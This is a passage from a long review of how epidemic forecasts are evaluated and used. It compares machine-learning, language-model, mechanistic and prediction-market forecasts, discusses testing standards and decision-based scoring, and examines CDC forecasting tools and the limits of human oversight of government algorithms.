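| TimeLLM, built on the language model GPT-2 | 0.394 | 1.050 |
| PatchTST, a neural network trained on flu-like illness only | 0.129 | 0.722 |
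| PatchTST, pretrained on flu hospital admissions | 0.124 | 0.678 |
| MultiFoundationCore, which combines pretrained models | 0.118 | 0.627 |

One week ahead, ARIMA's error was only about a fifth larger than the best model's, but four weeks ahead it was three times as large. This is partly because ARIMA forecasts one week at a time and uses each forecast as input for the next, so errors build up. The better networks forecast all four weeks at once.

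Pretraining helped most for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, and pretraining on related data helped more on average than using a large collection of unrelated time series. Forecasting models built on language models did worse than neural networks designed for numerical data. TimeLLM's error one week ahead was about 30 times larger without further training on flu data than with it.

The best model was the group's own. The study scored only single-number forecasts, so it offers no evidence on how well these models estimate their uncertainty, which matters more to a manager deciding whether to open a ward than a slightly better central estimate. Errors were somewhat larger for regions absent from the training data, with PatchTST's one-week-ahead error rising from 0.127 to 0.166.

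Prompting a language model directly for a forecast has done no better. In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) gave a language model eight weeks of COVID-19 hospital figures for each of 60 Pennsylvania counties and prompted it to predict the next number. Its forecasts followed broad trends but did not consistently beat simple baselines such as repeating the last value.

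The baseline had an advantage in this test because the figure was a 14-day average reported weekly, so next week's average shared about half its days with this week's. But a planner could use the same baseline for free.

Makkuni and Joshi got better results from a hybrid in which a language model forecast three related signals (intensive care beds, ventilator use, and web searches about loss of smell or taste) and an ordinary statistical model turned those into a hospital forecast. In several settings, the hybrid made fewer large errors than the statistical model alone, but it did not beat simpler methods everywhere.

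### Neural networks with the equations built in

Physics-informed neural networks are an attempt to combine machine learning with mechanistic modelling. Training penalises the network both for missing the data and for breaking a set of equations, which in epidemiology come from a mechanistic model. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such a network with an ordinary mechanistic model. Both used the same equations, which track people in 16 age groups as they move from susceptible to exposed, infectious, and recovered or dead.

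They first tested both on two artificial epidemics, in which each infected person initially infected 1.5 or 2 others, and then on weekly deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave. The table shows the WIS relative to a simple baseline, followed by the coverage of the 90% intervals.

| Model | Artificial epidemic, 1.5 | Artificial epidemic, 2 | London, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with equations | 0.22, 55% | 0.13, 32% | 2.63, 39% |
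| Mechanistic model | 0.19, 100% | 0.09, 100% | 3.88, 44% |
| Baseline | 1.00, 58% | 1.00, 59% | 1.00, 79% |

In the artificial epidemics, the network and the mechanistic model were both far more accurate than the baseline, and the mechanistic model was the better of the two. On the real data from London, both were far worse than the baseline. Rama and colleagues correctly point out that the network beat the mechanistic model there, but an official would have done better using the baseline.

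The artificial epidemics followed the same equations that both models assumed, so the models were almost certain to fit them. To compare the methods in their simplest form, the researchers deliberately left out London's March 2020 lockdown and the changes in people's behaviour. The failure therefore came from that simple set-up, not from mechanistic modelling in general. It also shows that a good score on simulated data is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a real epidemic, where people react.

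### Prediction markets

Prediction markets let people bet on an outcome, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. That price could in principle reflect news that models don't use. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) evaluated 16 markets on the betting site Polymarket on American flu hospitalisation rates between January and May 2026. The markets ranked in the bottom quarter of FluSight's entries. By two of three scores, the best mixture of the market and the FluSight ensemble gave the market no weight, and by the third, adding the market improved the score by less than 1%.

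The markets concerned cumulative rates, which cannot fall, yet traders in the first market placed almost 8% of the probability on values below the rate already reached. Betting volume was also low, at about $15,000 to $25,000 in an average week. For measles, which has no hub, a basic statistical model using only past case counts beat the markets every month from January to April 2026.

Dudley and Magdaleno averaged each market's score over the whole time it was open. They regard this as generous to the markets, because late prices reflect news the models did not have. But the average also includes early prices, from before traders had much information. Sixteen markets in one season are a small sample, and markets with more trading might do better.

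### Later data in earlier tests

Many of these comparisons were made after the epidemics, so they can include information that no forecaster had at the time, most often through revised counts. In the hypothetical region from the first section, a model tested a year later uses all 100 admissions for a given week, while a model running live the following week has only the 40 reported so far.

Banholzer and colleagues used case counts as they stood in January 2022, nine months or more after the weeks they forecast, and acknowledge that this may affect their results. Their five models can still be compared fairly because all had the same advantage, but their absolute accuracy is probably overstated. The problem is greater when only one side has the later data. Google's test on the 2024–25 season used data available on 1 May 2025, while the competing hub teams had forecast each week from the data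 available at the time. That difference may explain some of the gap between 26 and 29.

Jafari and colleagues say that they used each series as it stood on the forecast date, which is the right approach. But pretraining can still expose the model to data from after that date. Their hospital series covers roughly the three most recent seasons, and a test that holds back the latest years is likely to include the same winters. Unless the pretraining data ended before the test period, the model had already been trained on those waves in another form.

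Freezing the data can't remove what a language model learned about an outbreak in training. Makkuni and Joshi's hospital figures run from March 2020 to January 2022, and a recent language model was almost certainly trained on accounts of those waves. A county's name and eight numbers might be enough for it to identify the period. That would inflate its measured accuracy, which strengthens the finding that it did not beat simple baselines. If it had beaten them, nobody could have been sure whether the cause was forecasting skill or training on the outcomes.

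Choosing the winning model after seeing the scores has a similar effect. The engineers behind Flu Trends chose 45 searches out of 50 million because they fit past data, and searching over thousands of programs can lead to the same mistake faster. ERA guarded against this by selecting programs on one set of weeks and judging them on later ones. Testing in a live season is a stronger safeguard because the later data do not exist when the programs are selected.

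### One week, four weeks and a new disease

The choice of method matters little when forecasting next week's flu or COVID-19 numbers. In the comparison of flu models, a plain statistical model performed close to the best neural network, and Banholzer and colleagues found comparable scores for COVID-19 cases one week ahead. Spending on faster and more complete reporting would probably improve these forecasts more than a better model would.

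For forecasts two to four weeks ahead, the evidence favours models trained on data from many places and seasons, and ensembles of different models. Google's first place in a live forecasting season is the best single piece of evidence for machine learning so far. However, there was no consistent difference between model types in the hospital forecasting seasons up to 2024–25, which is a reason not to read too much into one year.

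None of the methods has a good record of forecasting months ahead. For the coming season, the CDC relies on an outlook that draws on expert judgement and scenarios. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the combined peak of respiratory disease fell within the range stated in August 2025, but that the individual diseases did not behave as the experts had expected. A hospital could have used that outlook to plan its total beds, but not its stock of flu drugs.

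Turning points remain hard to forecast with any kind of model. The SIR model in the first section produces a peak by itself, but most short-term mechanistic models assume that the reproduction number stays constant, which limits any advantage this might give them. In Arizona in January 2021, most of the mechanistic and statistical models that Banholzer and colleagues tested overestimated the peak two weeks ahead and did not predict the decline. The Gaussian process was the quickest to detect a decline.

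A machine learning model that depends on past seasons, such as boosted trees trained on twenty winters of flu, has no comparable data for a new pathogen like the one spreading in March 2020. Simple time-series models can start sooner, since those in the COVID-19 comparison used only two months of data, but even that much is unavailable in the first weeks of an outbreak. Forecasters then have to borrow data from elsewhere, as IHME did when it took the shape of its curve from Wuhan, or assume how the disease spreads and calculate the consequences.

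Machine learning models can learn from mechanistic ones. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) describes a model trained partly on simulated flu epidemics that teams had produced for a scenario hub. The model learns to turn random noise into plausible epidemics across places and weeks. For a new disease, modellers could simulate thousands of epidemics under different assumptions and train on those. The forecasts would then be only as good as the simulations, which can be very wrong when they leave out people's reactions, as they were for London's first wave.

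A government facing a new disease also has to compare policies, which requires reasoning about causes. Aygün and colleagues distinguish such reasoning from tuning a program to predict well, and a low weighted interval score (WIS) is evidence only of good prediction.

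## Tests and uncertainty reporting before a forecast guides a decision

A low score shows that a model predicted well on average across the weeks and places scored. A hospital manager needs to know whether the model is reliable enough for one decision in one place, perhaps while the epidemic is changing fast. Forecasters have an agreed standard for writing up their research, but no international standard sets out what evidence would show this reliability. According to *How does policy modelling work in practice?*, there is still no agreed guidance on how modelled evidence should guide policy in a health crisis.

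### The EPIFORGE checklist

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a 19-item checklist called EPIFORGE 2020. A panel of modellers and people who use models rated each item in a draft from 1 to 10, in three rounds of email voting in late 2019. The panel kept items that averaged 8 or more, dropped those below 5, and debated the rest at a meeting in January 2020. It settled the checklist before the COVID-19 forecasts discussed in earlier sections existed, although the paper came out only in October 2021.

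Many of the items, such as reporting the data sources and code, help other scientists repeat the work. The items in the table matter more to someone who has to act on a forecast, and each would have helped in an earlier episode.

| Item | What the forecaster should report | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The exact quantity forecast | Fauci described the CDC's modelled Omicron share as a share of sequenced samples |
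| 4 | Whether the forecast was live or made afterwards | Google tested its COVID-19 programs after the 2024–25 season had ended |
| 8 | Assumptions, including future policy | IHME assumed that every governor would soon order full distancing |
| 12 | A comparison with a simple benchmark | Google Flu Trends did worse than the CDC's own weeks-old figures |
| 14 and 15 | Uncertainty, in numbers and in plain language | Most news reports of the 73% Omicron estimate left out its range |
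| 16 | A time stamp and version number | Vallance's slide showed a model run that a lower estimate had replaced |

EPIFORGE covers what to disclose and sets no minimum level of performance. A team whose 95% intervals contain 40% of outcomes complies fully if it reports that number. Pollett and colleagues state that the checklist does not advise scientists on how to forecast. They wrote it for journal papers, though they think it could apply elsewhere. Governments acted on forecasts presented on a website, in a set of slides and in a few interviews, where no journal editor could ask for a checklist.

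Some items are easy to satisfy. A team may withhold its code if it gives a reason, and Pollett and colleagues accept fear of misuse as a valid reason. They also allow that a new disease may have no benchmark for comparison. That seems too lenient for short-term forecasts, because a baseline that repeats last week's number needs no other data.

### How often published models comply

Reporting was poor before the checklist. *A systematic review and evaluation of Zika virus forecasting and prediction research* (Kobres, Chretien and colleagues, 2019) found that only 43% of studies fully reported the uncertainty of their estimates. Some of the others may have addressed uncertainty in ways the reviewers did not record, such as comparing scenarios.

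A later review, *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, suggests that testing is still a weak point. It covers 38 studies, 30 of them published after 2020. Nineteen of the 38 studies forecast numbers for whole populations, and only three of those explicitly reported testing the model on a later period than the one used to build it. The other 16 may have run such a test without reporting it. Each review covers a single disease, so they are a rough guide to epidemic forecasting in general.

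Turning the checklist into a grade can hide a missing item. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers risk maps for mosquito-borne viruses, scored papers on nine criteria based on EPIFORGE. Each criterion was worth up to two points, and more than 15 points out of 18 earned a rating of "very high". A paper could score zero on any one criterion and still earn that rating with 16 points. An agency choosing a model should require some items regardless of the total score, because good documentation of the data can't make up for a missing test.

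### A sequence of tests

The tests below run roughly from the quickest to the slowest, so a weak model drops out before anyone spends a season on it.

The team tests its model on past seasons by running it for each week with only the data available at the time, including any gaps left by late reports. On 11 February 2026, for example, the CDC warned that fewer than 80% of hospitals in 26 states had sent complete flu data for the latest week. A test on the finished figures would not show how the model performs with such gaps. The team can run the model on the original data only if somebody saved the earlier versions, as the forecast hubs did.

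A forecasting model should at least beat a baseline, and the comparison has to cover the agency's own area, because most of the flu models in the 2025–26 season did worse than the baseline in at least one jurisdiction. Pollett and colleagues add that if a published model has already clearly beaten the simple ones, forecasters should compare their model with that one where possible.

An agency should check a model's interval coverage by epidemic phase and by place, because average coverage can hide poor results in some of them. Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain 99% of outcomes in 25 quiet weeks and 60% in five weeks of surge. Its average coverage is 92.5%, which is close to the intended 95%. Average coverage can also look good when a model does well in forty states and badly in ten. The agency should ask for separate figures for rising, flat and falling periods, and for the phase in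 which it expects to use the forecast. These figures will be rough because there are few surges and therefore few data points.

Forecasting models should be tested on synthetic outbreaks because past data contain only the epidemics that happened. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2025) used a simulator of individual people and their contacts to create 324 epidemics, each 300 days long. The study took the four disease settings that changed the hospital curve most, such as the chance of severe illness, and halved each one, left it alone or doubled it. It simulated every combination of these settings with four patterns of movement: constant, seasonal, interrupted by lockdowns, and taken from real data. Fourteen models then forecast the number of hospital patients 7 and 14 days ahead.

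The best model on average was a vector autoregression, a statistical model that forecasts several data series together, here hospital patients, infections and movement. Its average rank among the 14 models was 2.6 when transmission was high but 6.3 when it was low, behind six other models. A mechanistic model that used movement data was the best when transmission was minimal, but seven models beat it when transmission was high.

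The ranking also depended on how often data arrived. The vector autoregression had received daily figures for infections and movement, which agencies rarely have. Its forecasts got steadily worse as those figures came less often, while the mechanistic model's did not. Béchade and colleagues therefore prefer the mechanistic model for agencies that get weekly data. A test with perfect data would not have shown this advantage.

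They also found that disagreement between models is a warning sign an agency can check when a forecast is issued. The median ensemble's error was small when the models' forecasts were close together, but ranged from small to large when they were far apart. Agreement is less reassuring in a surge, because most of the American hub's case models underestimated the same waves.

Passing a synthetic test isn't enough to approve a model, though failing one can be grounds to reject it. All 324 epidemics came from one simulator, which gives an advantage to models that resemble it. The neural network and its mechanistic rival both had this advantage on artificial data, then failed on London's first wave. The test is most useful for checking how a model handles the events that made earlier forecasts fail, such as a contact rate that doubles within weeks or a backlog of old deaths that appears in one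 day's count.

Live forecasts should be scored before anyone relies on them. The team submits forecasts for a period while the agency makes its decisions without them. This prevents tuning to known outcomes and exposes late files, software errors and staff absences over Christmas. Agencies don't always wait for the results. In September 2026, the CDC had a public page of forecasts of emergency department visits for flu, but its evaluation of them was still to come.

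### Why a good average score can hide a bad decision

A model can pass all these tests and still lead to worse decisions than another model with a poorer score. In the ward example, preparing has a loss of 1 and being caught unprepared by a surge has a loss of 10. The expected loss from not preparing is 10 times the probability of a surge, so the hospital should prepare when that probability is above 10%.

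Suppose a model forecasts a 4% chance of a surge, but surges follow 15% of these forecasts. The hospital trusts the model and does nothing, which costs 1.5 on average, when preparing would have cost 1. The same 11-percentage-point error would not have raised the hospital's costs if the model had forecast 60% when the true rate was 71%, because the hospital would have prepared either way.

An average score counts errors of both kinds and also rewards accuracy in weeks when there was nothing to decide. The table compares two invented models over 100 weeks. Surges follow three of the 20 tense weeks and none of the 80 calm weeks. The Brier score is averaged over the weeks, and lower is better.

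| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of a surge, calm weeks | 0% | 6% |
| Stated chance of a surge, tense weeks | 4% | 15% |
| Brier score | 0.0279 | 0.0284 |
| Weeks in which the hospital prepares | 0 | 20 |
| Total cost to the hospital | 30 | 20 |

Model A scores better because its forecasts were more confident in the calm weeks. A hospital that chose it for its score would have paid 50% more.

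One way to check the model near the threshold is to count how often a surge came when it put the chance below 10%. This takes a lot of data. Three surges in 20 weeks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so they can't show whether the rate is above or below 10%. Pooling data from many hospitals helps less than one might expect, because their surges tend to happen at the same time.

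The threshold is also an estimate, because it depends on how well the preparations work, which forecast scores don't measure. If preparing prevents only half of the harm, the hospital's expected cost when it prepares is 1 plus 5 times the probability, and the break-even point rises to 20%. At a true rate of 15%, the hospital should then do nothing, and following model A would have led to the right decision by accident.

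### Scoring by who goes without

Some decisions divide a fixed supply among regions. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) score forecasts for this use. They work out how an agency that believed a forecast would divide the supply to leave the least need unmet. The forecast's score is the unmet need that this division would have left, given what the regions actually needed.

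A hypothetical agency has 200 spare beds to divide between two regions. The north will need 180 and the south 60, so at least 40 patients will go without a bed whatever the agency does. Forecast C predicts a need for 270 beds in the north and 90 in the south, while forecast D predicts 120 and 80. In this example, each forecast's uncertainty grows in proportion to its central estimate, so the best division under either forecast follows the same proportions as its estimates.

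| Forecast | Total error, in beds | Beds sent north and south | Patients without a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (270 and 90) | 120 | 150 and 50 | 40 |
| D (120 and 80) | 80 | 120 and 80 | 60 |

D is closer to the truth than C but leaves 20 more people without a bed. C is 50% too high everywhere, but when the supply of beds is fixed, only the split matters, and C's split is exactly right. If the agency had been deciding how many beds to buy, C would have led it to overspend.

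Gerding and colleagues applied their scoring rule to American forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations and found that it could rank models substantially differently from the weighted interval score. They take this as evidence that the usual scores miss some of a forecast's value. This also means no single ranking can serve every user, so an agency has to specify its decision before it can tell which model is best. The rule counts each missing bed equally, regardless of location, so an agency that wants to protect a remote region with no hospital nearby would need to change the weights.

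### Greece's border tests in 2020

A system that makes the decision itself can be easier to judge than a forecast. When Greece reopened to tourists in summer 2020, it had far fewer tests than arrivals. Hamsa Bastani, an operations researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues built a machine learning system called Eva to choose whom to test. Eva allocated tests across 40 border points, according to *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of such systems.

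Before arrival, travellers filled in a form with details such as their age, sex and where they were coming from. Eva grouped them by these details and used recent test results to estimate how many people in each group were infected. It then had to balance catching infected travellers that day with learning where the infections were.

Suppose that 1,000 tests in one group have found 10 infections, a rate of 1%, and that 20 tests in another have found none. Testing only the group with the higher observed rate would send every further test to the first group. But even if 14% of the second group were infected, 20 tests would all come back negative about one time in twenty. Eva therefore gave extra weight to groups with few test results. Such methods are called bandit algorithms, after a gambler who must try several slot machines to learn which pays best.

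Bastani and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and two to four times as many at the height of the season. It also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on each country's published cases, deaths or test results. Those published figures were a poor guide to which travellers were infected.

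Greece could not test the same travellers under two policies, so the comparisons rely on models of what the alternative policies would have found. They also count infections found at the border and don't measure how many were prevented inside Greece.

Eva was easier to study because it produced thousands of test results, each within days, and a wasted test did little harm, whereas lockdowns can't be studied this way. The review found no government that had relied solely on this kind of learning system for lockdowns or limits on movement.

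### How officials read uncertainty

Even a well-tested forecast has to reach decision-makers in a form they will use. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people across 46 countries about how they had used COVID-19 forecasts. Of these, 105 said they had been involved in policy discussions. The researchers also analysed 11 longer interviews.

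Respondents disagreed most about uncertainty. When asked what gave them confidence in a forecast, 18 of 25 people working in high-income countries and 10 of 12 in upper-middle-income countries chose an explicit statement of uncertainty, compared with 12 of 35 in lower-middle-income countries and 3 of 13 in low-income countries. Interviewees in poorer countries put more weight on knowing the source and being able to talk to an expert. People in all income groups often named contact with the modellers as a reason for confidence.

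In the interviews, one official described the choice as binary, whether or not to order more tests or sign off vaccines. A senior official in Iceland said decision-makers would ask whether things would be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same". To answer either question, officials need the probability of crossing some threshold, which a 95% interval doesn't directly give. In the ward example, a manager who had only the 95% interval of 50 to 170 would have had to guess the chance of passing 120.

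Poor understanding of the models was another barrier. Thirteen of 50 respondents in lower-middle-income countries said they had not understood the modelling method, compared with one of 33 in high-income countries. These groups are small, respondents volunteered and were recalling events from several years earlier, and the sample probably over-represents people who know modellers. The survey is reasonable evidence of what officials say they value, but it didn't test whether they read an uncertainty interval correctly or made better decisions because they had one.

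Experiments, mostly outside epidemics, have tested whether members of the public make better decisions when they see a forecast's uncertainty. In a 2012 article, the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company, who must pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they freeze. A hospital faces a similar choice when it decides whether to pay for extra capacity before a possible surge in patients. Participants who saw the uncertainty of the temperature forecast decided better, and trusted the forecast more, than those who saw a single temperature. Advice on whether to salt did not help by itself, but advice together with the uncertainty worked best.

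Admitting uncertainty may cost officials less public trust than they sometimes fear. In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that stating uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words instead of numbers. They published the results in 2020. One of Christen and colleagues' interviewees suggested labels like "high certainty" as more intuitive, but the experiments count against using them, because labels may reduce trust more even if they are easier to understand.

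An agency's choice of chart can also change how alarmed its readers are, even when the underlying data are the same. In late 2020, Lace Padilla and colleagues showed people the same COVID-19 death data in 34 styles of chart. Charts of the running total consistently made people feel at greater risk, while charts of weekly deaths had mixed effects.

Overall, the evidence favours publishing a numerical probability of crossing a stated threshold, with brief advice and a contact person. But these experiments did not involve health ministers in a crisis, and how ministers read intervals remains largely untested.

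### The CDC's October 2026 site

In October 2026 the CDC promoted a website on flu, COVID-19 and RSV. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) called it a forecasting website and repeated the agency's claim that it identifies outbreak peaks earlier than previous approaches did, by two to three weeks for states and up to a week and a half for communities. Halliburton's *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks* (2026) links to the website.

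CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* gives the probability that infections are growing now, meaning that R_t, the current value of R, is above 1. It is a nowcast of direction and does not forecast how many people will fall ill. The CDC warns on the page that R_t does not measure how much disease there is.

Missouri shows why the warning matters. In mid-October the site put the probability that flu was growing there at over 99%. According to Halliburton, 34 people statewide had entered hospital with flu in the first week of that month. Both can be true because flu can be growing while admissions are still low. A hospital that read "over 99%" as the chance of a surge would have opened a ward it didn't need.

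CDC's *Behind the Model* describes the statistical model the agency has used since June 2026 to estimate R_t. The model fits smooth curves to daily emergency department visits. It first corrects recent days for visits that hospitals haven't reported yet, then projects visits for the next two weeks. People with flu reach the emergency department about five days after infection on average, so today's infections will mostly show up in next week's visits. The model shifts the projected visits back by that delay to estimate current infections, then compares these with earlier infections to get R_t. The estimate of current R_t therefore depends on a short forecast. The model also borrows information from nearby areas, giving more weight to those linked by many commuters.

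Set against the standards above, the site does well on description and badly on evidence of performance.

| Standard | What the CDC has published |
|---|---|
| Clear target | Yes, the probability that infections are growing now |
| Stated weaknesses | Yes, including changes in severity, testing and reporting |
| Refusal to estimate from poor data | Yes, with written rules and a manual review |
| Archive of past estimates | Yes, weekly for COVID-19 and flu, according to the dataset description that Baselight copies |
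| Comparison with another model | Partly, with the agency's own previous method over the 2024–25 season |
| Comparison with a simple baseline | None on the method page |
| Coverage or calibration by phase and place | None on the method page |

The CDC reports that the new model matched or beat the old one, EpiNow2, at predicting a week ahead, but gives no scores. EpiNow2 came last of five models at warning of sharp rises when Banholzer and colleagues tested them on COVID-19 cases. Matching it is therefore weak evidence that the new model gives good early warning, which the agency promotes it for.

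The evidence for the previous version is better. CDC's *Partnership Spotlight* describes a check with New Mexico's health department in the summer of 2024. The agency published estimates each week from early data and later compared them with the final counts, which is the right way to test them. The estimates detected the rise in COVID-19 in May, and in September they helped distinguish a real decline from one that only reflected missing reports. But the check covered one wave of one disease, using the old model's state and national estimates, so it doesn't show whether the new local estimates are reliable.

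The claim about peaks needs its own test. Some lead time is plausible, since infections peak before visits do. But a tool that flags peaks early will sometimes raise false alarms, and neither the method page nor the news reports give the rate. An outsider could calculate it from the archive.

The site's "not changing" label is also easy to misread, because it covers any area where the probability of growth is between 25% and 75%. Infections there may be flat, or the estimate may be too uncertain to show whether they are growing or shrinking. Halliburton reports that some counties in central Missouri had this label for flu with a 58% probability of growth. "Uncertain" would have been more accurate, and the percentage shown beside the label is more useful than either label.

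### The season outlook

The CDC publishes a season outlook for planning months ahead. Its *Respiratory Disease Season Outlooks* (2024) describes the outlook as a mixture of expert judgement, historical data and modelling. In August 2025, the CDC said the combined peak of hospital admissions for COVID-19, flu and RSV would "likely" be within 20% of the previous winter's.

| Weekly admissions per 100,000 at the peak | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
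|---|---|---|---|
| All three combined | 19.5 | 16.6 | −15% |
| COVID-19 | 4.2 | 2.0 | −52% |
| RSV | 3.9 | 3.0 | −23% |

The combined peak fell inside the range, as the CDC noted in its own evaluation. But in its outlook, the agency had expected COVID-19 to be similar to the previous winter or worse, and COVID-19 peaked at less than half the previous winter's level. In a December update, weeks before the peak, the agency still expected a similar level. Its scenario projections for COVID-19 were nearly right about the date of the peak but overestimated its height.

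The agency also counted RSV as consistent with the outlook, calling the fall approximately 20%. The published figures give a fall of 23%, and allowing for rounding doesn't bring it under 20%. The difference is trivial for a hospital, but it is a small example of why someone outside the agency should evaluate its outlooks. RSV also peaked in late February, when it usually peaks in December or January. For a hospital that had sent its extra children's nurses home by then, the timing of the peak would have mattered more than its height.

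"Within 20% of last year" is close to a baseline forecast with a range around it. The CDC gave no probability for the range, so nobody can check its calibration. Even with a probability, a check would take decades because there is only one combined peak a year. Still, the CDC stated its expectation in numbers beforehand and published an account of its misses, which is more than any government did in the episodes of 2020 and 2021.

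### When there is no time to test

The most serious objection to all this is that outbreaks keep growing during testing. If infections double every four days, they grow elevenfold in two weeks. For a disease that is three weeks old, a season-long live trial is impossible and there are no past seasons to replay. Officials already complain about lateness, and in Christen and colleagues' survey, late delivery was the most common barrier in upper-middle-income countries.

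However, an agency can do much of this work before an outbreak by running synthetic tests, setting up archives and agreeing on a baseline in a quiet year. Forecasts can also be late for reasons other than testing. Teams began submitting flu forecasts for the 2025–26 season on 22 November, but the CDC first published them on 12 December, two weeks before the national peak.

Some faults also show up almost immediately. One day of reported deaths across fifty states was enough to show that IHME's first prediction intervals were too narrow, even allowing for noisy reporting. Officials could have kept using the forecast with a warning attached while IHME fixed it.

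Many urgent decisions don't have to wait for a model to be tested, because they don't depend on its forecast. If a hospital should prepare once the chance of a surge reaches 10%, it doesn't need to know whether the chance is 40% or 70%. When admissions are doubling every few days, simple counts are enough to show that the chance is far above 10%, so the hospital can act while the model is still being tested.

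An untested model is most dangerous when it is the only reason for a decision, especially a decision to do nothing. If preparing means a loss of 1 and being unprepared for an outbreak means a loss of 10, a false reassurance adds a loss of 9 and a false alarm adds a loss of 1. India's forecast of no second wave was a false reassurance. A false alarm can do more harm than a false reassurance when the precaution itself is harmful, as the antibody pause was for patients with Delta, and the harm from a false alarm is much greater when the precaution is closing schools.

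A forecast probably needs more testing when the decision it guides is harder to reverse. A manager can reasonably open a ward based on a model with a week of live scores, because the ward is easy to close again. Before closing schools for a long period, a government should have a model that has beaten a baseline through at least one surge, or openly admit that no such model exists and that it is acting on judgement.

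The objection still partly holds. In the first weeks of a new disease, a government may have to decide whether to take drastic measures without any tested model. EPIFORGE, live scoring and synthetic outbreaks would not have changed that in March 2020, but with them officials would have known sooner which numbers they had reason to trust.

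## Human oversight and legal responsibility

After a forecast passes its tests, someone still decides whether to accept, change or ignore it. Most rules on government algorithms rely on that person to catch errors that testing missed, and some evidence exists on how well people do this. There is less law on who is responsible for a wrong epidemic forecast, and the closest precedents involve a storm and an earthquake.

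### People against models in Germany and Poland

The crowd forecast that adapted quickly to Germany's restrictions of November 2020 came from a website run by Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, who describe it in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022). Volunteers looked at past counts and set a median and a range for each of the next four weeks. From October 2020 to March 2021, the researchers averaged the entries and sent the result to the German and Polish COVID-19 hub. Thirty-two people took part, 17 of whom called themselves experts, and about six contributed to a typical forecast.

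For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd had a relative weighted interval score (WIS) of 0.89, meaning 11% less error than an ensemble of the other teams' models. A mechanistic model that the same researchers ran without manual adjustment scored 1.40. For deaths, the crowd scored 1.26, worse than the ensemble. The difference makes sense because news of coming restrictions helps people forecast cases, while deaths follow mostly from cases already counted and are easier to predict with a model than by intuition.

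The crowd was also badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals for cases contained 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. A manager who relied on these intervals would have greatly underestimated the chance of running out of beds.

The comparison was small. The rival ensemble contained about five models on average, half of the volunteers submitted only once, and the only two people who forecast every week were study authors. A follow-up, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, ran from May to August 2021 and found the crowd roughly level with the European hub's ensemble on both cases and deaths, though the result varied with scoring details. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews both studies and an earlier one on American flu. It concludes that people tended to forecast cases better than the models, but that in the COVID-19 studies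 they forecast deaths less well than the ensemble.

None of these studies tested oversight. The volunteers made their own forecasts, whereas an official who reviews a model's output has already seen its number and may find it hard to form an independent judgement. The studies do support including human forecasts in an ensemble, where a hub can score them like any others.

### Epidemiologists' training in AI

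People need to understand how a tool fails in order to check it. In late 2024 a team led by the Public Health Agency of Canada surveyed 105 people in field epidemiology training programmes in Canada, Europe and the United States. *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs*, a news article from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, reports that 66% used AI in their work but only about one in five had received any training in it. A quarter of the users had ethical concerns, including overreliance.

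The survey has little direct information on forecasting. Among the users, 87% used ChatGPT, and the most common tasks were fixing errors in code (91%) and writing it (75%). But epidemiologists write the code that cleans admission records and fits models, so a mistake there can affect a forecast that nobody thinks of as AI. Fewer than half of the people invited responded, and those who did may have been keener on AI than the rest. The tools have also improved greatly since 2024, and the CDC issued a training resource on AI for these programmes in August 2026.

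In an emergency, the last person to review a forecast may know much less than an epidemiologist. Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues, in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (2026), note that large emergencies move decisions from health experts to elected officials such as governors, often because only they hold the legal powers. They propose training and clear governance for officials who use AI advice. That would help, but a governor is unlikely to learn how prediction intervals work in the first week of an outbreak.

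### Green's objection to the human in the loop

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

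Much of the evidence on human oversight suggests that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. They defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and they fail to act when the system raises no alarm. Training reduces this "automation bias" but doesn't remove it. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer can make the problem worse by increasing trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. People don't necessarily show good judgement when they override an algorithm either. American judges often overrode risk scores that recommended release, which led to more detention and wider racial gaps.

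Green also argues that if a rule makes a human reviewer the safeguard, the reviewer becomes the obvious person to blame when something goes wrong, although senior officials chose the system and a vendor built it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation, and the companies behind the system blamed its users.

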